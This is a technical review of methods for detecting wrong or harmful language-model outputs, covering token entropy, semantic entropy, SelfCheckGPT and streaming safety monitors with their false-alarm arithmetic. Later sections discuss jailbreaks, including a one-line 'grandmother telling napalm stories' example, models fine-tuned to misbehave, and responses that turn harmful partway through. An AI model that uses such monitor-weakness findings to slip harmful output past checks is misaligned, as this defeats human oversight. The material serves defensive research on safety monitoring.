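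Post-training can also change what the probabilities mean. Chat models commonly go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed this on several tests. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, for example, lowers a probability of 0.95 in a choice between two tokens to 0.81. The adjustment preserves the order of these two-token probabilities, so it improves calibration without making P(True) any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

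### The effect of the decoding strategy

The method of choosing tokens also affects these scores. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine deterministic methods on trivia questions, summaries, German–English translation and code. Their main models were chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They calculated the sequence log-probability and average entropy of each output.

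The prediction–rejection ratio measures how well uncertainty estimates identify low-quality outputs. The evaluator discards the most uncertain outputs first, tracks the average quality of those that remain, and compares the result with discarding the worst outputs first. A score of 100 matches that ideal order. The score can be negative when good outputs have higher uncertainty than bad ones.

Contrastive search, which discourages repetition, did best on average. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that this is because repetition makes models overconfident. The gain over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is only 0.4 to 1.3 points on Llama 3 and Zephyr, a Mistral-based model. Contrastive search also has the better reported averages on Llama 2, but the seven scores listed for sequence log-probability average the same for both methods.

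Other decoding methods made far more difference. Contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's probabilities using those of a weaker model, raised the translation score of average entropy on Llama 2 from 31 to 58 under one quality measure. On Llama 3, under a different quality measure, it lowered the translation score of sequence log-probability from 82 to −57. An uncertainty estimate that works well with one decoding method may therefore be misleading with another.

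An alarm threshold chosen under one decoding method may not suit another, even if the uncertainty score ranks answers almost as well under both. On trivia questions, Llama 3 had an average entropy of 0.80 with greedy decoding and 0.41 with DoLa, a method that amplifies knowledge from particular layers. The prediction–rejection ratio, which measures the quality of the ranking, fell only slightly, from 20.3 to 18.4. An answer with average entropy would trigger an alarm set at 0.6 under greedy decoding but not under DoLa.

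Hashimoto and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after RLHF and found no general harm. The ratio fell on trivia and tended to rise on translation. This is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues, because the ratio measures ranking and ignores calibration. Direct preference optimisation, another way of training on human preferences, improved fewer of the scores. Its training objective can push probability towards the most likely token, which leaves less information in the rest of the distribution.

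Almost all the scores for code were negative, including those for greedy decoding on all three models. In this test, programs that passed tended to receive higher uncertainty estimates than programs that failed.

### Results from 2026

Villani and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of entropy, using eight sets of questions and ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and the GPT-4.1 family. For the commercial models, they had the probabilities of only the top 20 tokens at each position. Other language models judged which answers were wrong.

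Depending on the question set, average entropy had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75 on GPT-4o-mini and between 0.57 and 0.78 on Llama 3 8B. Perplexity had the same AUROC to three decimal places in all 16 cases. Two different formulas are unlikely to match this closely, so both scores were probably calculated from the same entropies, and the experiment cannot show which is better.

Villani and colleagues argue that averaging token entropies discards useful information. They pooled the entropies of all tokens in right answers and compared them with those from wrong answers. The distributions differed significantly in 72 of 80 combinations of model and question set, and their shapes differed in all 80, even after the difference in means was removed. But the differences were small, with a median gap between the means of 0.19 standard deviations. If the entropies followed a bell curve, a single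 token's entropy would separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

Their own score combines the average and the maximum. Let F(z) be the share of tokens in known correct answers whose entropy is at most *z*. The Calibrated Entropy Score is then

CES = √(F(average entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

If the average exceeds 80% of normal token entropies and the maximum exceeds 98%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or 0.89. A version without labels, which builds F from all answers, works about as well. On the two models above, its mean AUROC is only about 0.005 higher than that of average entropy. The researchers also built F from the same answers they tested, which may make the score look slightly more accurate than it is.

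Villani and colleagues prove that the false positive rate falls exponentially as the answer grows, provided that token entropies are independent. The guarantee is weak early in a response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a threshold half a unit above the normal average entropy, the bound guarantees a false positive rate below 5% only after about 830 tokens. The bound is loose, so real error rates may be much lower, but they also report that the score loses power below ten tokens, and a short answer such as "Born in Lyon." has only four.

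### The 2024 benchmark on partial output

Xie and colleagues, whose claim about post-generation analysis is the starting point of this report, had already computed such scores on partial responses in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*. Their benchmark covered eight methods, eight models and seven datasets. Four of the methods were average and maximum entropy, and average and maximum "likelihood". The "likelihood" names are misleading because both scores use −log p, so the maximum comes from the *least* likely token. The other four were a random alarm, two methods that read internal activations, and SelfCheckGPT, which checks answers by querying a language model.

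The models ranged from the first LLaMA to GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The definition of "unsafe" was very broad and included false answers, toxic text, poor translations and code that failed its tests. The AUROCs below are for open models. The TruthfulQA column gives the mean over four models, the toxicity column the range over the same four, and the two code columns are for CodeLLaMA alone.

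| Method | TruthfulQA (false answers) | RealToxicityPrompts (toxic continuations) | MBPP (code) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average entropy | 0.76 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Average "likelihood" | 0.71 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Maximum "likelihood" | 0.71 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Random alarm | 0.55 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

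The random alarm should score about 0.5. With 2,400 toxicity prompts, chance alone would rarely move it by more than 0.03, so its scores of up to 0.58 suggest a problem in the evaluation. Entropy scores 0.62 on toxic text, barely better than the random alarm's 0.58. It also has no obvious connection to toxicity, since a model can generate toxic text with low entropy. The result of 0.76 on TruthfulQA is more convincing, although Xie and colleagues do not report how much of each response the methods were given.

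They also measured "safety gain", the share of all outputs that were unsafe and correctly flagged. Maximum entropy did best on MBPP, with 0.64 out of a possible 0.65. But safety gain does not count false alarms, so a method can score well by flagging almost everything. The paper also reports a cost measure that penalises false alarms, and the published values imply that maximum entropy flagged about 98% of the failing programs and about 95% of the working ones.

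The entropy and likelihood scores each took about 0.00001 seconds per output, because the model had already computed the probabilities. SelfCheckGPT usually took more than a second. Xie and colleagues therefore recommended the faster scores where both AUROC and time matter.

That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim in their introduction that uncertainty estimates are mostly "only suited" to finished text. Half of the methods in their benchmark are uncertainty estimates that run on unfinished text. The claim is true of methods that compare several complete answers, including some of the work they cite on uncertainty estimation, but not of token entropy, which is available at every step of generation. Researchers in 2024 may well have concentrated on finished text, but these scores don't require it.

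Accuracy is the more serious obstacle to using token entropy during generation. An AUROC of 0.76 may be good enough for selecting which finished answers to review, but a streaming check with the same score would either miss many false answers or cut off many true ones.

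## Uncertainty measured by comparing several responses

Uncertainty scores based on token probabilities can be high just because the same answer can be worded in several ways. One remedy is to ask the model the question several times and compare the meanings of its answers. This takes several times as much computation, and it works only on answers complete enough to have a meaning.

### How semantic entropy works

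Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method and tested it on more models and subjects. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

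The calculation starts with sampling several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed between them. At a temperature near zero, the model would repeat its most probable answer ten times, so the answers would agree whether or not they were correct. If the temperature is too high, the model starts to make mistakes even on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Kuhn and colleagues found that the choice of temperature can affect the results a lot, while Farquhar and colleagues found that the details made little difference.

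The program then uses entailment to group the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other. "He was born in Lyon" and "Lyon is his birthplace" pass this test. "He was born in Lyon" also entails "He was born in France", but "He was born in France" does not entail "He was born in Lyon", so those two answers go into different clusters. The program has to compare the answers together with the question, because an answer like "Lyon" does not state anything by itself.

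To compare responses, Kuhn and colleagues used a second model, a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the same task, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

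The last step assigns a probability to each cluster *c* and computes the entropy over clusters:

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x).

In the simplest version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, P(c | x) is the share of the samples that fall into the cluster. Suppose a model names the birthplace of the little-known composer ten times, with this result:

| Meaning | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* log *p* |
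|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Born in Lyon | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Born in Paris | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Born in Marseille | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had meant Lyon, however they were worded. Ten different cities would give log 10, or 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples.

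The standard version uses token probabilities instead of counts. It adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each cluster and divides each sum by the total. If the sums are 3.6 for Lyon, 1.5 for Paris and 0.4 for Marseille, the shares become 0.65, 0.27 and 0.07, and the entropy falls to 0.82. The two versions performed about equally well in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, so a customer who receives only text, without token probabilities, can use counts with little loss in performance.

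Kuhn and colleagues show the effect of clustering with a smaller example. Three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If they are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 with or without clustering. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge into a cluster with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

The clustering can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the other way round, so the program put the two kinds of answer into separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether the day matters depends on why someone is asking, which an entailment test does not account for.

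### Checking one response against the others

Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, not a separate score to each answer. In the composer example, the score is 0.90 whether the user receives the common answer, Lyon, or the rare one, Marseille.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses similar samples to score a single response. According to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), it checks whether independently sampled responses support or contradict the main one. One version uses an entailment classifier to estimate how strongly each sample contradicts the response, and averages the results. Another compares the texts with BERTScore, which measures similarity using word vectors.

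Suppose the user receives one of the ten composer answers and the other nine serve as the samples. If the user's answer is Lyon, four of the nine contradict it, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44. If it is Marseille, all nine contradict it, and the score is 1. SelfCheckGPT can therefore distinguish a model's usual answer from one it rarely gives. Both methods give the lowest possible score when the model repeats the same mistake every time.

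### Longer texts

A biography contains many claims, and two samples may agree on some and differ on others. Almost no two samples would then entail each other, so nearly every sample would end up in its own cluster.

One fix that Farquhar and colleagues considered is to regenerate each sentence several times from the text before it and compare the results, but this fails because the new sentences often cover different subjects. After the same opening, one sample may describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. The samples then differ in the order of the facts, and the model may be able to state all of them correctly.

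One method splits the finished text into individual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer. For the claim that someone was born in Lyon, it might write "Where was she born?" The original model then answers each question three times, and the program computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

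The researchers tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 claims and labelled each as true or false by hand. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two simpler methods, one that asked the model whether the claim was likely to be true and one adapted from P(True). When the operator discarded at least a fifth of the claims, those that remained were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with discrete semantic entropy. With only 21 biographies from one model, small differences like this one could easily be due to chance.

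### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment used 400 short-answer test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and maths word problems. Six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in one sentence. The researchers withheld the source passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question, they sampled one answer at a low temperature and tested whether the semantic entropy of the ten other samples predicted that this answer was wrong.

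Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of whole answers without clustering and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

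Consistent errors limit how high the AUROC can go. Suppose 60% of a model's errors are arbitrary (confabulations) and always have higher semantic entropy than any right answer, while the other 40% are consistent and have an entropy of 0, like every right answer. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80, even though the method catches every confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. For an operator who needs to catch all wrong answers, the relevant score is the lower one, which includes consistent errors.

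The newest broad comparison is much less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues ran 16 methods on 17 datasets for the OpenHalDet benchmark. They used newer models and gave every method the same generated responses. Methods that compare samples received five samples per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged which responses were wrong. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over the benchmark's question-answering datasets.

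| Method | Needs several samples | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | yes | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | yes | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | yes | 72.9 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| Entropy without clustering | yes | 66.1 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| Perplexity | no | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
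| Model judges its own answer | no | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Stated confidence | no | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |

Among these methods, semantic entropy ranks last on three of the four models and second to last on Llama 3.2. It ranks below entropy without clustering on all four. This is the reverse of the 2024 result. The pattern extends beyond question answering. The published results allow 30 comparisons between semantic entropy and perplexity across the models and the benchmark's eight types of task. Perplexity, which needs only one response, does better in 25 of them.

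Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. The benchmark uses five samples instead of ten, which gives a coarser estimate and leaves more questions tied at an entropy of 0. Two of its question-answering datasets are multiple choice, where an answer can be a single letter, so there is little variation in wording for clustering to remove. On maths problems, where the models write out their reasoning, semantic entropy scores 50.9 and 51.6 on the two Llama models, about the same as guessing. Two correct solutions that take different steps may well fail the mutual entailment test and so end up in different clusters. The models and the method of labelling errors also differ, and the benchmark's results don't separate these causes. The advantage that Farquhar and colleagues measured may therefore depend on using one-sentence answers and ten samples.

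SelfCheckGPT does better, but its ranking changes with the model. On maths problems with Llama 3.2, its entailment version scores 76.6 and perplexity scores 66.6. With the larger Qwen3 model, the entailment version scores 61.1 and perplexity scores 77.6. An operator would have to test the methods on their own model and task before generating extra samples.

### The cost of each answer

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to each question in addition to the one the user receives, so the model writes about eleven times as much text. The program must then compare the sampled answers. In the worst case, every answer has a different meaning, and testing all 45 pairs in both directions takes 90 calls to the entailment model.

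The program usually needs fewer comparisons, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. If the six Lyon answers come first, then the three Paris answers and then Marseille, it compares 12 pairs, which takes 24 calls. Kuhn and colleagues say this step takes little compute compared with generating the answers, since their entailment classifier is far smaller than the main model. That is less clear if GPT-3.5 does the comparisons.

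Long texts require more computation. The 21 biographies contained about seven claims each. If each claim leads to two questions and each question needs three new answers, the model must generate 42 answers for one biography. Further calls are needed to extract the claims, write the questions and compare the results.

In OpenHalDet's measurements on Llama 3.2, methods that generate several responses consistently required more computation than those that reuse a single response. The extra samples helped little on question answering but were more useful on reasoning and code.

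Getting more information out of each sample can reduce the number of samples needed. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, needed 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same AUROC, which would reduce ten samples to about six. The standard estimate treats the share of samples giving each answer as that answer's true probability, which causes errors when there are few samples. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten samples will miss the second answer. The estimated entropy is then 0, although the true entropy is 0.20.

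Ciosek and colleagues use a Bayesian estimator, which starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and updates it with every sample. The starting belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. For *K* possible meanings, *N* samples and *c_j* samples with meaning *j*, the expected entropy is

E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ ((α + c_j) / (Kα + N)) × ψ(α + c_j + 1),

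where ψ is the digamma function and α sets the strength of the starting belief. With three possible meanings and α = 1, ten matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.47 instead of 0, because ten samples can't rule out rarer answers.

The estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If the model gives "Born in Lyon." a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Lyon" must have a probability of at least 0.9, since other wordings can only add to it. With three possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.39. This bound is especially useful when there is only one sample, because a single answer always forms one cluster of one, and the count alone does not change the expected entropy in the formula above. Ciosek and colleagues report that their estimator is still useful with one sample, so the information must come mostly from the answer's probability. Using this probability requires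 access to token probabilities, which discrete semantic entropy does not need.

The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the researchers estimate it from a small training set. They can also vary the number of samples by question, sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so that easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones. An application can then know the average number of samples in advance, but not how many a given question will need.

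Other methods avoid the extra samples. *Shed-Hd* (Vathul, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to recognise errors from the sequence of token entropies in one response. The network has about 650,000 parameters, few enough to run on a phone or another device with little computing power. It was tested on a version of Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters. It did better than classifiers trained on hidden states when the training and test questions came from different datasets, and about as well when they came from the same one. Semantic entropy probes instead predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single response.

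Vathul and colleagues kept only the first 64 token entropies of each response and report no significant loss in performance, so much of the useful information may appear early. But their network reads the entropies both forwards and backwards, and they trained it on finished responses, most of them presumably short answers to factual questions. They did not test whether it would work partway through a long response.

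### Why the comparison needs complete answers

Entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false, such as "He was born in Lyon." A fragment such as "He was born in" makes no claim, so it can't entail anything. An entailment classifier will still return a label for a pair of fragments, but that label has no clear meaning, and neither do clusters built from it.

An operator could instead take an unfinished response, let the model complete it ten times and compare the completions. The result depends heavily on where the response stops. After "Born in", the ten completions might split six, three and one among three cities, for a semantic entropy of 0.90. One word later, the text reads "Born in Lyon", all ten completions include Lyon, and the entropy about the birthplace is 0, although the added word gave the model no new evidence. The check therefore has to run just before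 the model states the fact in question, and in a long text nobody knows in advance where that will be. Repeating the sampling at every token would include that point, but it would multiply the already large amount of computation.

Splitting a text into claims does not have this problem, because each claim gets a new question. The method needs a complete claim, but a long response contains many of those before it ends, so an application could in principle check each sentence as the model finishes it, if users accept the wait.

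For short answers, an application can also draw all ten samples before it shows the user anything and decline to answer if they disagree, because semantic entropy describes the question. Farquhar and colleagues propose refusing such questions as one use of the method. This check happens before the user sees an answer but after the model has written ten complete ones, so Xie and colleagues' 2024 claim largely holds for this family of methods.

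### Whether disagreement is a sign of harm

Everything so far concerns false answers, but a safety check also needs to catch harmful ones, and there is no general reason to expect a model's responses to vary when they are harmful. Ten suggestions for a cat's name may all differ, which gives the maximum entropy of 2.30. A model without safety training might describe the same method of making a poison ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. Similarly, a model that has mistakenly learned from its training data that bleach and ammonia are a good combination will consistently recommend this dangerous mixture.

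Disagreement about whether to answer at all is also an unreliable sign. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines cases where a model refuses one wording of a harmless request but accepts another with nearly the same meaning.

A model can also misbehave consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven training methods that make a model's outputs more alike across related inputs or repeated samples, using 108 models already fine-tuned to misbehave in controlled ways. The effects varied significantly, but as the title indicates, such training can reinforce the bad behaviour. Low disagreement between a model's responses after such training would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe.

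*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) includes a direct test of semantic entropy as a harm signal. AI agents attempted four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper, with limited human help. Three failed, and the fourth tried to use semantic entropy to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The agents hypothesized that a jailbreak makes this training conflict with the instruction in the prompt, so repeated answers would mix refusals, evasions and compliance. In their example, a user asks the model to play a grandmother who tells stories about making napalm.

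The agents used a variant of semantic entropy that clusters answers by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent the content of a text) instead of by entailment. They tested it on Llama and Qwen models with the JailbreakBench and HarmBench benchmarks. It missed between 85% and 98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures of variation between the answers consistently did better. Between 73% and 97% of the misses occurred because the models refused in nearly the same words every time.

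These numbers are less alarming than they look, because a refusal is a safe response. Suppose the detector misses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and 80% of the misses are consistent refusals. In those 72 cases the model wrote nothing harmful, so a check on its output should let the responses through. The experiment is good evidence against using semantic entropy to recognise harmful prompts, but it doesn't measure how well semantic entropy recognises harmful answers, which would require labelling the answers.

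The evidence also has weaknesses. The project was originally meant to show that the detector works. When the detector failed, an agent changed the aim to investigating the failure, so most of the final hypotheses came after the first results. Humans had to identify degenerate outputs and tone down the claims in the draft. The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors, where three AI reviewers and one human mostly rated it a borderline accept. They criticised the small range of models, the unusual variant of semantic entropy and the lack of a comparison with detectors that read the content. Trehan and Chopra limit their conclusion to this variant of semantic entropy.

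*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the earlier result. It reports that an entropy score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 on Gemma 7B.

But this score uses only the tokens of the prompt. The model generates no answers, so the score does not measure disagreement between them. The researchers take the hidden states from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and convert them directly into a probability distribution over the next token, a technique known as the logit lens. They compute the entropy at each position in the prompt, and the score is the fraction of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a particular direction. If the entropies are 5.1, 4.8, 4.9, 4.2 and 3.9, three of the four steps go down, so the score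 for a downward trend is 0.75. The direction depends on the model, because entropy tends to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma.

The choice of harmless prompts matters even more. The main result used harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and from the harmless part of the WildJailbreak dataset. When Nikolenko and colleagues instead used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style, the average AUROC fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built, not whether its content is harmful. They had not yet compared the score with simple features such as length and topic, which might explain part of the high AUROC in the main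 result.

They also did not check whether any of the prompts led to a harmful response, so their result does not contradict the failure of semantic entropy. The two studies measured different quantities and labelled only prompts. A score computed from the prompt has the advantage of being ready before the model writes its first token, but it cannot change if the response turns harmful halfway through.

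## Why a judgement of a whole response does not transfer to a partial one

To catch a response that turns harmful partway through, a check has to run while the response is being generated. A detector made for finished responses will return a score for each prefix, but that score does not measure what the operator needs to know.

### Harm so far and future risk

Let r(x, y) be the harm of a complete response *y* to a prompt *x*, where 1 is harmful and 0 is harmless. Llama Guard and similar detectors estimate r. To decide whether a response should continue, an operator needs its future risk, V, which is the average harm of all the complete responses that the prefix could become:

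V(x, y≤t) = Σ P(z | x, y≤t) × r(x, y≤t z).

Here y≤t is the first *t* tokens of the response, and the sum runs over every continuation *z* the model could write. *Predict, Don't React* uses this quantity as the training target for its monitor.

There are far too many possible continuations to add up, so researchers estimate V from rollouts, which are sampled continuations of the prefix to the end of the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a company's report on its own detector, gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If three of ten rollouts from this opening are usable recipes for a poison, the estimate of V is 0.3.

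A whole-response detector treats the same eight words as a complete answer. It estimates r(x, y≤t), the harm the text would do if it ended here. The correct value is close to 0, because half a sentence that names no ingredients would not help a poisoner. The detector can therefore score the text so far correctly without giving any warning of the recipe.

A partial response can also fail a check that the whole response would pass. Llama Guard's self-harm guideline requires a link to health resources. If a model nearly always adds the link in the last sentence of a supportive reply, the future risk of a violation is close to 0 throughout, but a streaming check that applied the guideline to each prefix would cut the reply off before the user saw the link.

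Estimates of V are noisy. If the true value is 0.3, there is about a 3% chance that all ten rollouts are harmless. *Predict, Don't React* used 16 rollouts per prefix, four from each of four models, and scored them with Qwen3Guard.

The choice of rollout model matters because V depends on what a model tends to write next. A monitor trained on rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone stopped 93.8% of unsafe test responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 85.9% for one trained on rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. The Llama version also raised slightly more false alarms. Future risk therefore depends on the model as well as the text. The same opening may be low-risk from a model with safety training but high-risk from one without it, and a detector that takes only text as input cannot directly identify which model produced it.

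### What an exact forecast could achieve

Even an exact V of 0.3 does not show whether a particular response will turn harmful. Of 1,000 responses that reach a prefix with this value, about 300 will. Stopping all of them loses about 700 harmless answers, and letting them all continue delivers about 300 harmful ones.

Waiting can help, because the next few tokens carry information. Li and colleagues give the example of a response that condemns poaching as illegal, continues with "However", and then offers a step-by-step guide to it. Suppose V is 0.3 just before that word. The model writes "However" a quarter of the time, after which V is 0.9, and it writes something else the rest of the time, after which V is 0.1. These numbers are consistent, because V before a token is always the probability-weighted average of V after it:

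0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

An operator who stops generation only after "However" ends 250 of the 1,000 responses, and 225 of those would have been harmful. Of the other 750, 75 will turn harmful, and the check has to catch those later.

If V were exact and the system stopped each response as soon as V reached a threshold θ, every stopped response would have had at least a θ chance of turning harmful. On average, at most a fraction 1 − θ of the stopped responses would therefore have been safe. With θ = 0.8, that is at most one in five, however long the responses are and however often the check runs.

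The guarantee also means that at θ = 0.5, the system stops at most one safe response for every harmful one. If 1 in 1,000 responses would turn harmful, it wrongly stops at most about 1 in 1,000 responses. It also stops every harmful response, because V equals r once the response is complete, but it may not do so until the last word.

Real detectors offer no such guarantee, because their scores are not exact. The score has to be right at the moment it first crosses the threshold, and good calibration on finished responses does not ensure this. A system that checks every token and acts on the first high score tends to act when the score is too high by chance.

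### How false alarms accumulate

As with maximum entropy, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the response. If a detector checks a safe response after each of its 500 tokens, and has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each prefix, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the false alarm rate per prefix would have to be about 0.002%.

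This arithmetic is only illustrative, because neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token and their errors are correlated. The share of safe responses that trigger an alarm can range from 0.1%, if all the errors fall in the same 1 in 1,000 responses, to 50%, if no two errors fall in the same response. An operator can therefore infer very little from the error rate per token about how many users will lose a good answer, and has to count false alarms over whole responses.

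Checking only at the end of each of the 25 sentences would lower the 39% to 2.5%, if the error rate per check stayed the same. Requiring two flagged tokens before stopping would lower the 39% to 9%, but the reduction would be smaller if the errors are correlated. Both changes would delay stopping a harmful response.

Another approach is to set the threshold using complete streams. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) does this for generated video, choosing a threshold that a harmless stream should have only a small chance of ever crossing. With 112 harmless streams for calibration and a target of 1%, as many as 3.5% of new harmless streams crossed it. This is not surprising, since 112 streams are few for estimating a 1-in-100 event. A second model cleared every false alarm, so viewers lost no harmless videos. The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how much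 harmful material a viewer sees before the score crosses the threshold. It also assumes that future streams resemble the calibration streams.

### The measured loss

Li and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on complete responses judge prefixes. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on FineHarm. Each detector judged the complete test responses, then every prefix of those responses. In the second test, a response counted as harmful once enough of its prefixes had scored above a threshold. The table gives the results in percent. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and harmful responses.

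| Detector | Input | Recall, safe responses | Recall, harmful responses | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT | complete | 96.92 | 95.95 | 96.44 |
| ModernBERT | prefixes | 90.70 | 96.46 | 93.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | complete | 96.80 | 94.54 | 95.74 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | prefixes | 87.57 | 90.57 | 88.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | complete | 98.15 | 98.28 | 98.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | prefixes | 79.19 | 98.67 | 87.79 |
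| Qwen2.5-7B | complete | 93.29 | 92.28 | 92.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prefixes | 63.18 | 98.44 | 78.60 |

Most of the loss comes from false alarms. The 7B detector flags 37% of the roughly 1,600 safe responses in the test set when it judges prefixes, up from 7% when it judges whole responses. That is about 600 false alarms instead of 110. Recall on harmful responses rises for three of the four detectors, because each extra prefix is another chance to flag them.

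These results use the best settings that Li and colleagues found. For the 7B detector, a response counted as harmful only after ten prefixes had scored above 0.9. Rare, independent errors would almost never produce ten flags in one response, so the errors probably come in runs, with the detector wrongly flagging a safe passage and continuing to flag it as the text grows. These were the strictest values the researchers tried, and a stricter rule might have recovered some of the loss.

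The loss grows from 3 points of macro F1 for ModernBERT to 14 for the largest Qwen model. Size may not be the cause, because the paper gives only one result per model and the 7B detector was already the weakest on complete responses. A detector can be trained to judge unfinished text accurately, at least on this dataset. Li and colleagues trained a 7B model with labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses, and it reached a macro F1 of 97.45 while the text was still arriving.

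Detectors trained on much more varied data have a similar problem. *SentGuard* reports a streaming false positive rate, which is the share of safe responses that a detector flags at the end of at least one sentence. The table compares this rate with the F1 score on complete responses for two test sets, in percent.

| Detector | F1, XSTest | Safe responses flagged, XSTest | F1, StreamSafe | Safe responses flagged, StreamSafe |
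|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 92.3 | 5.2 | 95.3 | 45.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 94.7 | 5.7 | 95.4 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 90.4 | 15.2 | 91.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 89.0 | 4.4 | 91.0 | 27.1 |

On StreamSafe, all four detectors have a slightly higher F1 than on XSTest, but they wrongly flag several times as many safe responses. If StreamSafe had equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, an F1 of 95% would mean a false positive rate of at most about 10% on complete responses, far below the 45% for prefixes.

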